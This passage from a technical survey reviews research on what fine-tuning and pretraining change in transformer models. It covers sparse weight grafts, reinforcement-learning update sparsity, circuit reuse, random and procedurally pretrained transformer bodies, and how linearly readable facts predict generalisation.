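The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The grafted model uses the fine-tuned value where the mask is 1 and the pretrained value everywhere else.

Their procedure begins with a mask that selects the 0.001% of weights that moved furthest in fine-tuning. It then lets the mask take values between 0 and 1 and adjusts them for 100 steps of gradient descent to reduce the error on the task. Neither set of weights changes. The final mask selects at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. As a further test, Panigrahi and colleagues went back to the pretrained model and trained only the selected weights. The scores, in percent, were:

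| Task | Full fine-tuning | Grafted weights | Selected weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| News topic | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 87.4 |
| Whether two questions are paraphrases | 79.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 |

Selecting the weights that moved furthest, instead of searching for them, worked much worse, so how far a weight moves is a poor guide to its importance here too. The grafted models' confidence also matched their accuracy better than the fully fine-tuned models' did.

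The search may supply some of the skill, because it uses the task's labels. The choice of 8,500 weights from 85 million can alone encode about 125,000 bits. However, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave the same answer on about 95% of test examples in single-sentence tasks, which suggests that the graft reproduces much of what fine-tuning learned.

A larger limitation is that the result depends on the optimiser. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain gradient descent, but when they fine-tuned with AdamW, a common alternative, no small set of weights worked well. AdamW gives most weights steps of similar size, which probably spreads the skill across more weights. Small grafts worked again when they added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved. Fine-tuning therefore does not always concentrate a skill in a few thousand weights.

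### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to change only a small set of weights, without any search for which ones to change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, even though training could have altered all of them. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were scattered across nearly all the matrices, and runs with different random seeds changed many of the same ones.

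The researchers then repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed in the original run. The new models had almost the same weights as the originals and matched or beat them on every test. In one case, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 69.8% to 72.2%.

However, much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives 0.000003 as a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning. If each step moves the weight by about that much, the stored value changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction. The trainer's 32-bit copy records every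 step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same after an update.

Rounding may not fully explain the sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates a real preference for changing some weights over others. The visible changes from reinforcement learning overlapped less than chance would predict with the weights most involved in each matrix's strongest directions, a pattern that distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write, which requires little change.

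The updates also had nearly full rank, at more than 99% of the maximum. An update whose changes are scattered across a matrix nearly always has high rank, whether or not the task needs so many directions. The rank that full fine-tuning produces is therefore weak evidence about the lowest rank that would work, and the result is compatible with the success of rank-1 LoRA in reinforcement learning.

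### Strengthening an existing circuit

Individual weights reveal little about what a model computes. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) instead looked for a circuit, a set of attention heads that together carry out a task. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in box F", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completes 66% of the prompts correctly, compared with 14% for guessing.

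To find the circuit, they ran the model on each prompt and on a version with different boxes and objects. They copied activations from the second run into the first, one path between heads at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They worked backwards from the output, discarded heads that contributed little, and were left with 72. Some heads collect information where the box's label first appears. Others work out the position of the matching object and pass it to the last word of the prompt, where a final group looks up the object at that position.

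They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing the output of every other head with its average. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

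Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. Arithmetic training, which had nothing to do with boxes, made the original heads better at the task, but they account for less than half of the 16-point gain. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic models, they found about 175 heads, including most of the original ones. The new heads did the same jobs. Fine-tuning seems to have both improved the existing mechanism and recruited more heads to it.

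To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of particular heads from the models fine-tuned on arithmetic into the original Llama. Copying from the heads that look up the object raised Llama to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. This is partly expected, because those outputs carry the answer. Copying from the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially, even though their outputs carry the object's position rather than the object itself. Llama's unchanged layers could use both kinds of output, so fine-tuning had kept the original encoding. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models.

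### A linear map from base to fine-tuned states

If fine-tuning mostly rearranges what is already there, a simple formula might predict the fine-tuned model's hidden states from the base model's. O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, tested the simplest candidate, a single matrix. For each training text, they took the base model's state $x$ at one layer and the fine-tuned model's final state $y$, and chose the matrix $W$ that minimises the average of $\|Wx-y\|^2$. They call $W$ a task matrix. For a new text, they multiply the base model's state by $W$ and pass the result to the fine-tuned model's output head. For RoBERTa-large, the accuracies in percent included:

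| Task | Linear probe, last layer | Task matrix, best layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a tweet (6 labels) | 58.9 | 66.0 | 91.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 71.2 | 76.3 | 88.7 |
| The same question, with misleading wording (HANS) | 81.3 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| Purpose of a banking query (77 labels) | 64.3 | 83.2 | 92.0 |

The matrix was necessary. Passing the base model's states straight to the fine-tuned head gave only 1.7% on banking queries.

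O'Brien and colleagues describe the output head as another matrix, $V$, so the prediction depends on $VWx$. Since $VW$ is a single matrix, the whole procedure is a linear classifier on a frozen state, and a linear probe at the same layer could represent the same classifier. The task matrix's advantage over the probe must therefore come from reading a better layer, from learning to match the fine-tuned model's whole state instead of just a label, or from both. The choice of layer probably matters a good deal, since the best layers for banking queries were among the first five of 24. On a smaller model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, the ordinary probe beat the task matrix on three of seven tasks.

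The results therefore add to the evidence that a probe of the last layer misses readable information. But on emotions, the best task matrix scored 25 points below full fine-tuning, so a linear rearrangement of any one layer does not explain most of the gain from fine-tuning there.

### Learning a feature that pretraining lacked

Inherited weights can also help a network learn something that none of its existing features capture. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved this in a simplified setting. The input $x$ has $d$ random coordinates, and the right answer is a sum of $m+1$ features:

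$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\max(0,\;w_i^{\star}\cdot x)$$

Pretraining has already recovered the first $m$ directions $w_i^{\star}$ exactly. The network has one spare neuron, whose weight vector is very short and points in a random direction. Fine-tuning has to turn this vector towards the missing feature.

Training runs at two speeds. The output weights adjust so fast that they always fit the current features as well as possible, while the vectors inside the neurons move slowly. Under this scheme each vector keeps its length, and only its direction $u_i$ changes:

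$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\frac{1}{\|w_i\|^2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}$$

A neuron with a short vector turns faster, for two reasons. A short vector has an effect only if its output weight is large, and a large output weight magnifies the vector's gradient. A movement of a given size also turns a short vector through a larger angle. For the same value of $\partial L/\partial u_i$, a spare neuron of length 0.01 therefore turns 10,000 times as fast as an inherited one of length 1, so it can align with the missing feature before the inherited neurons have noticeably moved.

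Boursier and Flammarion proved that, with high probability, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn one new feature, however many features $m$ the network inherits. The proof requires the features to be orthogonal and $d$ to be at least a constant times $m^2$. Learning all $m+1$ features from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to $md$. The inherited features account for the rest of the answer, so the examples only have to determine one new direction.

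Fine-tuning here teaches the network a new feature rather than eliciting one it already has, because no neuron in the pretrained network detects that feature. Pretraining still means that the network needs much less training to learn it.

The benefit also depends on how training updates the inherited weights. In a simulation with 20 inherited features, 500 coordinates and 4,000 examples, head tuning stopped improving early because the inherited features did not include one that the task required. Full fine-tuning at a single speed fitted the training data almost perfectly but distorted the inherited features and did worse on new data. Training the head first, which Kumar and colleagues proved safe when the pretrained features are perfect, only delayed the damage. When a feature is missing, the head first settles on the wrong weights for the others, and correcting those weights later distorts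 the features. Two-speed training and a penalty on moving the inherited vectors both gave much better results, but needed many more passes through the data.

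## Transformer layers given a new vocabulary

Wu, Liu and Potts swapped the words in BERT's input, which made its word embeddings misleading, and still found the pretrained weights useful. A more drastic test is to keep the pretrained transformer body, replace its embedding table with random numbers, and train only the new table on another language or kind of data. The body has never received these vectors, so it can help only if training finds vectors that its existing computation can use.

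Keeping the body frozen after the vocabulary swap tests whether its computation is reusable as it stands. Training every weight instead tests how good a starting point the body is, as in the experiments that reinitialised BERT's layers.

### Learning a second language through the embeddings

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, used the frozen version to move an English model to other languages. They pretrained BERT on English text, then froze its transformer layers and trained a new embedding table on Wikipedia text in a second language, with the same pretraining objectives. Next they restored and froze the English embeddings, and fine-tuned the transformer layers on labelled English examples of a task. Finally, they swapped in the second language's embeddings and tested the model on the task in that language, without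 training it on any labelled examples in that language.

The tasks were XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and XQuAD, which asks for the passage of a text that answers a question. These are averages over all the test languages, including English, out of 100:

| Model | XNLI (15 languages) | XQuAD (11 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT trained on top of word vectors aligned in advance | 60.1 | 39.5 |
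| English BERT with new token embeddings | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| The same, with new position embeddings and noise during fine-tuning | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| The same, with small trained layers added to the body | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| BERT pretrained on English and the second language together | 71.1 | 67.0 |

An English transformer body given only new token embeddings came within 3.3 points of joint pretraining on XNLI. Adding new position embeddings, which allow for differences in word order, helped on XNLI but failed completely for Turkish and Hindi on XQuAD. The word vectors in the first row came from a separate procedure that did not use BERT. Vectors trained through the frozen body did much better, which suggests that the body's computation shaped them into a form it could process.

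To see what had transferred, Artetxe and colleagues reversed the direction, pretraining models on other languages and transferring them to English. They conclude that knowledge of word meaning transfers better than knowledge of syntax. On subject-verb agreement, one of the transferred models scored 58.4%, compared with 86.5% for a model pretrained on English. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the scores were 56.9% and 59.1%. The small gap on the second test is limited evidence of transfer, because guessing gives 50% and even the English model did not do much better.

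The method also depends on the starting model. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) repeated the embedding swap with XLM-R, which was multilingual from the start, and got much worse results than with the original model in every experiment. The paper attributes this to XLM-R keeping different languages, or at least different scripts, in separate regions of its embedding space, so that randomly initialized embeddings do not end up in the right region.

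Artetxe and colleagues trained the embedding table for 250,000 steps. It has 32,000 tokens with 768 numbers each, or about 24.6 million parameters, so the embeddings could have learned a great deal themselves. None of the models they compared had a randomly initialized body, so the experiment cannot separate what the body pretrained on English contributed from what any transformer would have contributed.

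### Bodies pretrained on artificial languages

Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) included that control in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*. They pretrained small three-layer networks on invented languages, froze them, and trained only new English word embeddings, which also served as the output head. They then measured perplexity on English sentences, where lower is better. A perplexity of 160 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a uniform choice among 160 words.

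The tokens of the invented languages were just numbers. In the simplest languages, every token was independent of the others. In another, each sentence had a random "topic" that made some tokens likely to occur together. The most structured languages consisted of matching pairs of tokens, like opening and closing brackets, which were either nested, as in "( [ ] )", or allowed to cross, as in "( [ ) ]".

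Bodies pretrained on independent tokens did worse than bodies with random weights, especially in recurrent networks. Context does not help predict an independent token, and a probe confirmed that these bodies preserved less information about neighbouring tokens than random bodies did. Bodies pretrained on the topic language did better than random ones. Nested pairs gave the best result of any artificial language, with a perplexity of 160.6 in the transformer, compared with 175.7 for crossing pairs.

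The advantage of nesting depended on the two members of a pair being different tokens. When they were the same, as in "5 8 8 5", the nested language did worse in the transformer than the crossing one, at 212.4 against 191.9. Ri and Tsuruoka argue that different tokens are more realistic, because grammatical relations usually connect different words, such as "I" and "am".

Natural languages did better than all the artificial ones, and the choice of natural language hardly mattered. Bodies pretrained on Japanese or Spanish predicted English about as well as a body pretrained on English, so what survives the loss of the vocabulary must be quite general. Ri and Tsuruoka suggest that it is the ability to represent each token using the tokens at particular positions around it. This explains the failures well but the successes less well, since among the artificial languages the nested one gave the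 best predictions without preserving the most context in the probe.

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) went further by applying a language model to tasks outside language. It froze the attention and feed-forward weights of GPT-2 and trained new input and output layers, along with the position embeddings and the rescaling parameters, on numerical computation, image classification and protein structure. The results were comparable to those of a transformer trained from scratch on each task. This is striking because the frozen layers had processed only text, but the comparison does not show how much of this performance frozen layers with random weights would achieve.

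### What random layers can do

Zhong and Andreas, in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, measured this directly. They drew the weights of the transformer body at random, froze them, and trained only the token and position embeddings and the output matrix. The bodies had two layers. One task was to add two numbers modulo 199. In the recall task, the input lists up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then repeats one marker, and the model must give its value. The other tasks were adding ten-digit numbers and judging whether a string of brackets balances. Median accuracies, in percent, were:

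| Task | Random body, width 1,024 | Random body, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Recall | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| Balanced brackets | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 |

A wide random body is enough for all four tasks. A narrow one is not, and the reason is probably the number of directions it offers. Suppose an untrained attention head happens to score two vectors $x$ and $y$ by

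$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2-x_3y_3-x_4y_4$$

If training gives marker "a" the embedding $(1,0,0,0)$ and marker "b" the embedding $(0,1,0,0)$, each marker scores 1 with an earlier copy of itself and 0 with the other marker, which is part of what recall requires. Embeddings along the third and fourth coordinates would make the head attend away from earlier copies of the same marker. The head needs no training because the embeddings can be restricted to coordinates where it already matches copies. A wider body has more such coordinates.

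Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection, and their measurements support it. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the random model's embeddings, compared with 42% in the fully trained model's. When they trained the embeddings of a random body to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the imitated model's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. Random layers seem able to supply only computations that fit into a few dimensions.

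They also do poorly at tasks that require a lot of stored information. On a task of memorising 262,144 arbitrary associations, a fully trained model got 80.5% right and stored 2.88 bits per parameter, while a model with a random body got 4.5% right and stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter. On simple children's stories, a random-body model of width 512 with about 10 million trained parameters reached a loss of 2.64, roughly the same as a fully trained model of width 32 with 0.7 million. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random-body model's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense, with sentences such as "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower."

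Tests of skills such as recall and arithmetic therefore need a comparison with a random network of the same width as the pretrained one. Success at natural language is better evidence that pretraining helps, because random layers are much worse at it.

The control's performance also depends on which parts are trained. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output matrix, the random body scored 17.7% on recall and 0.4% on new modular additions. The untrained encoders used to check probing results also had only a classifier trained on top, so their low scores understate what random layers can do with suitable inputs. Hsu and Lai prove that their lookup construction still works when the embedding and output maps are random too, so that only the prompt is chosen.

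A network can also contain familiar mechanisms even if its body was never trained. Zhong and Andreas found attention patterns in their random models resembling those of induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. In modular addition, the embeddings of the numbers formed circles, as they do in fully trained models.

### Pretraining on brackets, copying and sorting

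Recent work uses artificial data as a short first stage before ordinary pretraining. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data generated by simple programs, replaced the embeddings, and then trained all the weights on a new task. Because no weights were frozen, their experiments measure how good a starting point the pretrained transformer layers are.

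Some of their programs generated nested or crossing brackets. Others generated tasks in which the model had to copy, reverse or sort a sequence, remove duplicates from it, merge two sequences, or track a stack as items were added and removed. Another program was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update according to their neighbours. The first experiments used two-layer models of width 16 and averaged most results over ten random seeds.

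The largest gain was in recall, on nearly the same task that Zhong and Andreas used. Accuracy was 11.3% without the first stage and 98.3% after pretraining on nested brackets of four kinds. Predicting a closing bracket requires finding the right opening bracket earlier in the sequence, which is similar to finding a marker. Shuffling the tokens within each pretraining sequence removed the gain.

This result depends on the model's width. Zhong and Andreas's fully trained model of width 16 also failed at recall, scoring 12.0%. At width 1,024, even a model with a random body was perfect, so bracket training would bring no improvement on this task. A narrow network can evidently represent the solution, since it reaches 98.3% after bracket training, but ordinary training rarely finds it.

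The benefits also depended on the task. The best source for ten-digit addition with the digits reversed was the cellular automaton, which raised accuracy from 76.4% to 91.1%. Pretraining on eight kinds of nested brackets raised sorting accuracy from 82.7% to 98.7%. But nine of the thirteen sources made sorting worse than starting from random weights, and pretraining on reversal lowered its accuracy to 16.7%.

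To find which weights carried the gain, Jiang and colleagues kept only some of them and reset the rest to random values. Attention-only transfer keeps the attention layers, and MLP-only transfer keeps the feed-forward layers. On recall, where a model without the first stage scores 11.3%, the accuracies were:

| Pretraining data | All weights kept | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, four kinds | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
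| Copying | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Reversing | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Tracking a stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |

After pretraining on copying, transferring only the attention layers gave a recall score 80 points higher than transferring all the weights. The attention layers had learned something that recall needs, and the feed-forward layers interfered. After pretraining on stack data, the feed-forward layers did not always interfere. The standard deviation across seeds was 39 points when all the weights were transferred, which suggests that some runs learned the task and others made little progress.

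The bracket data showed the opposite pattern. Transferring everything worked almost perfectly, but transferring either part alone gave no gain. The benefit depended on having both parts together, much as BERT's layers lost most of their value when shuffled. A low score after attention-only transfer therefore doesn't show that the attention layers learned nothing useful.

### Is it just a better scale?

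As with BERT, the gains might come only from well-scaled weights. Jiang and colleagues tested this by taking the best pretrained model for each task and shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes and destroys their arrangement. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Task | No first stage | Best first stage | Same weights, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3 | 98.9 | 17.2 |
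| Five-digit addition | 59.1 | 87.8 | 61.0 |
| Ten-digit addition, reversed | 76.4 | 90.1 | 82.9 |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 |

Scale explains almost none of the gain in recall or ordinary addition. In sorting, however, the shuffled weights kept 11.5 points of the 16-point gain, so scale alone may explain much of it. Results for reversed addition varied by more than 20 points between seeds, too widely to estimate how much of the gain comes from scale.

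Teaching attention heads to concentrate on a few tokens doesn't fully explain the benefit of the first stage, because what the heads attend to also matters. In a model pretrained on stack data, transferring three of the most concentrated heads worked about as well as transferring all the attention layers. But when Jiang and colleagues forced three heads in an ordinary model to concentrate just as narrowly, recall stayed far below that of the pretrained model.

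The parts can come from different models. Jiang and colleagues combined attention layers pretrained on removing duplicates with feed-forward layers pretrained on the cellular automaton, then trained the combined model on each task. It averaged 89.3% across the four tasks in the table, compared with 57.4% for a model with no first stage and 80.6% for the duplicate-removal attention layers alone.

### From brackets to web text

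The first stage also helped larger models learn ordinary text and code. Jiang and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models on about 2 million tokens of procedural data before training them on web text or code. These models needed only 55% as much web text, or 67% as much code, to match models without the first stage. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, given 82 million procedural tokens, needed 66% as much web text or 75% as much code.

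The approach also works outside text. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that first training a model to reverse sequences reduced its error by 4.8% in predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, even with pretraining on real molecules in between. They also cite Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who found that formal languages improved transformers that process images.

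In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used richer data, generated by an automaton on a 12 by 12 grid. A small random neural network determines how each cell changes in response to its neighbours. Each sequence uses a different network, so a model has to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. They trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on 164 million tokens of this data, replaced the embeddings and output head, and then trained all the weights on text.

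A first stage on the automaton lowered perplexity on web text from 14.66 to 13.82, and a first stage on nested brackets lowered it to 14.36. The automaton's gain is much larger than the standard deviation across four seeds, which was 0.01 with the automaton and 0.02 without a first stage. A first stage of the same length on ordinary web text gave 14.69, no improvement. Brief training on text apparently gives the transformer layers little that remains useful with a new vocabulary, unlike the full pretraining that Artetxe and colleagues used.

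Lee and colleagues also ruled out simple effects of scale. In a 400-million-parameter model, the automaton lowered perplexity from 17.83 to 16.32. Giving a new model only the basic statistics of the pretrained weights lowered it to 17.77, and a formula designed to imitate pretrained models' attention patterns lowered it to 17.81.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the automaton teaches a general ability to infer rules from context. Their pretrained models had 22 times as many heads that behaved like induction heads as random models did. The improvement on text is stronger evidence about the transformer layers than this count, because the trained embeddings were gone by then. The models still had those embeddings when Lee and colleagues counted the heads, and Zhong and Andreas showed that trained embeddings can produce such patterns in random layers.

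### Attention or feed-forward layers?

The two groups disagree about which transferred layers help with natural language. Jiang and colleagues found that attention-only transfer worked best for pure code, while MLP-only transfer worked best for encyclopedia articles and web text. With MLP-only transfer, their model needed 42% of the web text to match the baseline, compared with 55% when they transferred all the weights. Transferring all the weights worked best for code with comments and for mathematics problems written in words.

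Lee and colleagues started from a fully pretrained body and reset one part at a time. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most on both web text and code. Keeping the feed-forward layers and rescaling parameters hurt performance on web text but hardly affected code. They conclude that attention layers learn general ways of tracking dependencies, while feed-forward layers store patterns specific to the data.

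The groups agree that transferring the whole body is not the best choice for web text, but they disagree about which half to discard. Jiang and colleagues find their result puzzling, because other research suggests that feed-forward layers store facts, and sorted numbers contain no facts about the world.

Differences in the data probably explain part of the conflict. Lee and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers transfer only when the artificial data resembles the target, and sorting or merging lists of tokens may suit text better than grids of cells do. The models also differ in size by a factor of about thirteen.

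The length of the first stage may also matter. Lee and colleagues used roughly 80 times as many artificial tokens as Jiang and colleagues' smaller models needed. In the molecular experiments, Friedemann and colleagues found that the benefit usually peaked and then disappeared as the model came close to mastering the artificial task. Attention-only transfer delayed or prevented this decline, which suggests that the feed-forward layers were becoming too specialised. This would be consistent with feed-forward layers being useful after 2 million tokens and harmful after 164 million. However, MLP-only transfer lost most of the benefit in the molecular experiments even when the first stage had a well-chosen length, so length is unlikely to be the full explanation. Repeating both kinds of transfer on web text after first stages of several lengths would test whether length matters there.

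Neither result supports a general claim that transferable knowledge resides in one type of layer. Even on recall alone, the results pointed to attention for copying data but to the combination of both parts for bracket data.

### Gains that depend on the random seed

Some of the reported gains may be unreliable. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) estimated that training first on bracket data reduces the training tokens a 1-billion-parameter model needs by 33%, but the estimate came from a single run. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with smaller models in Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English and Finnish. They used two tokenizers, four bracket languages and three random seeds.

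For the smallest models, this gave 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and brackets. The first stage helped with all three seeds in 20 of them and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, whether it helped or hurt depended on the seed. English was by far the most favourable language, with consistent gains in seven of eight combinations, so testing only English would have given too optimistic a picture. One recipe, 128 kinds of nested brackets with the Llama 3 tokenizer, worked consistently in all six languages.

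These results are most directly relevant to brackets. Lee and colleagues' gains from the automaton were many times larger than the variation between their four seeds. Jiang and colleagues report a single perplexity for each model with no measure of spread, so their improvements at 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters are harder to judge.

Riazhskykh and colleagues also tested whether training on brackets gives the body a template for grammar. If it did, languages in which the lines connecting grammatically related words often cross should gain more from crossing brackets, but the researchers found no stable correlation of this kind. They also point to an experiment by Kumar, Lango and Dusek (2025) in which crossing brackets worked better than nested ones, contrary to Ri and Tsuruoka's result. Both kinds of brackets require a model to connect distant tokens, and this general skill is a likelier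 explanation for the gains than any resemblance to a particular language's grammar.

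## Which known facts fine-tuning can build on

Training on brackets or cellular automata can give a network general mechanisms, but no facts about the world. Ordinary pretraining also supplies facts, such as that Paris is in Europe. Fine-tuning may be able to build on only some of these facts, even if the model can recall them all.

### New names for known answers

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by building new facts on known ones. They took relations that pretrained models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label. Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra", so the new relation pairs Paris with "crab". They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the new labels for some places, then tested the model on the rest. The training sentences never mention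 continents. They describe a novel in which each entry in a book has an animal as its emblem, and state that the emblem of Italy shows the crab. If Munich is one of the test places, the model can do better than chance on it only by using something that Munich has in common with places like Paris and Italy.

Mehri and Schütze measured three things for each relation. Generalisation is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the held-out subjects, using a sentence with new wording. Recall is the pretrained model's accuracy on the original relation, for example whether it continues "Paris is located in" with "Europe". Linear readability, which they call pre-linearity, is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the original answer from the pretrained model's hidden state at the last token of the subject.

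The probe uses only the 16 directions in which these states vary most, at a layer chosen by cross-validation. Its score is its accuracy on subjects absent from its training data, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. In all three measurements, the model or probe chooses among the relation's possible answers, and every answer counts equally, however many subjects share it.

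The study covered 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and 70 relations, including companies and their headquarters, and towns and their population bands. Every model learned the new labels of its training subjects perfectly, so the relations differed only in how well the labels extended to other subjects. These are the correlations with generalisation across the 70 relations, with the lowest and highest values among the 11 models:

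| Predictor | Held constant | Correlation with generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability | Recall, number of answers, number of training subjects, frequency of subjects in text | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | Linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.9 means that readability accounts for about 81% of the variation in generalisation between relations. With all four controls, it accounts for between 49% and 67% of the variation that the controls leave unexplained. Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if they support this kind of learning and "inert" if the model can recall them but cannot build on them. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when they replaced the animal labels with words from thirteen other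 categories.

The probe also predicted some of the fine-tuned models' mistakes. If a model labels Munich "zebra", for example, the label translates back to Asia, which the probe may also have ranked highly for Munich. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 errors and compared them with several possible explanations, splitting the credit when more than one matched. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, and the pretrained model's own top three for 11.5%. When they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors, the shares fell to 8.8% and 7.3%. The probe therefore predicts individual mistakes better than recall does, though two-thirds of the errors fit neither.

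### Why the correlation leaves the cause open

Part of the correlation between readability and generalisation follows from the experiment's design. Replacing the label "Europe" with "crab" doesn't change which places belong together, so the probe and the fine-tuned model have nearly the same task. Both must sort new subjects into groups after training on other members of those groups, whereas recall involves no training. A relation whose groups are easy to learn from a few examples will therefore tend to score well on both measures.

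A group may be easy to learn because of cues in the names rather than knowledge of the relation. For example, a town's name often hints at its language and region. Mehri and Schütze excluded two relations about spelling, but their four controls do not include a network with random weights, which would show how much a classifier can learn from the names alone.

A linear classifier with 16 inputs can predict the result of training billions of weights. This is still informative because full fine-tuning could in principle have built new features for the relations the probe did poorly on, as in Boursier and Flammarion's simplified network. It evidently did so only to a limited extent here, perhaps because the training sets were small.

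To establish cause, an experiment would have to change how readable a relation is while leaving the facts the same. The results also cover only full fine-tuning, the first token of each answer, and relations in which several subjects share an answer. They do not show whether a soft prompt or a LoRA update would depend on readability in the same way.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

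Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, came closer to such an experiment by controlling what the model read in pretraining. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people. The test questions asked about the other half, whose biographies the model had read but whose questions it had not. Accuracy, in percent, was:

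| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five with different wording, facts always in the same order | 41 |
| Five with the same wording, sentences in random order | 70 |
| Five with different wording, sentences in random order | 96.6 |

When each person had only one biography, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. The facts were therefore in its weights, but neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning taught it to answer questions about them. A model five times larger also failed.

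Probes suggested why. Allen-Zhu and Li froze the transformer body and trained linear classifiers on the last layer's hidden states at different points in a biography. They also trained a very small update to the embeddings. When the model had been trained on only one version of each biography, the probe identified a person's employer about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five varied versions, the probe was nearly perfect from the start, before the text had mentioned any of the facts.

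If the facts always come in the same order, a model can link the employer to everything before it, as in "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta". That link predicts the next word well but doesn't help answer a question that gives only the name. Birth dates were a partial exception, with 33% accuracy even after training on a single version, because they came straight after the name. Across all the versions of the data, the accuracy of a probe given only a person's name closely tracked that of the fine-tuned model.

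The same biography can also become more useful when the model is pretrained on other people's biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people to the pretraining data, then fine-tuned on questions about those people. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each still had only one biography, with its sentences in random order. The model seems to have learned from the varied biographies to attach facts to names in general.

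Because Allen-Zhu and Li chose the pretraining data, they could show that variety makes facts both more readable and easier to use. But variety may help fine-tuning in some other way, and readability may only accompany the improvement. The models were also small and trained only on biographies, although *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites evidence that small models trained on such data store and use facts much as large ones do.

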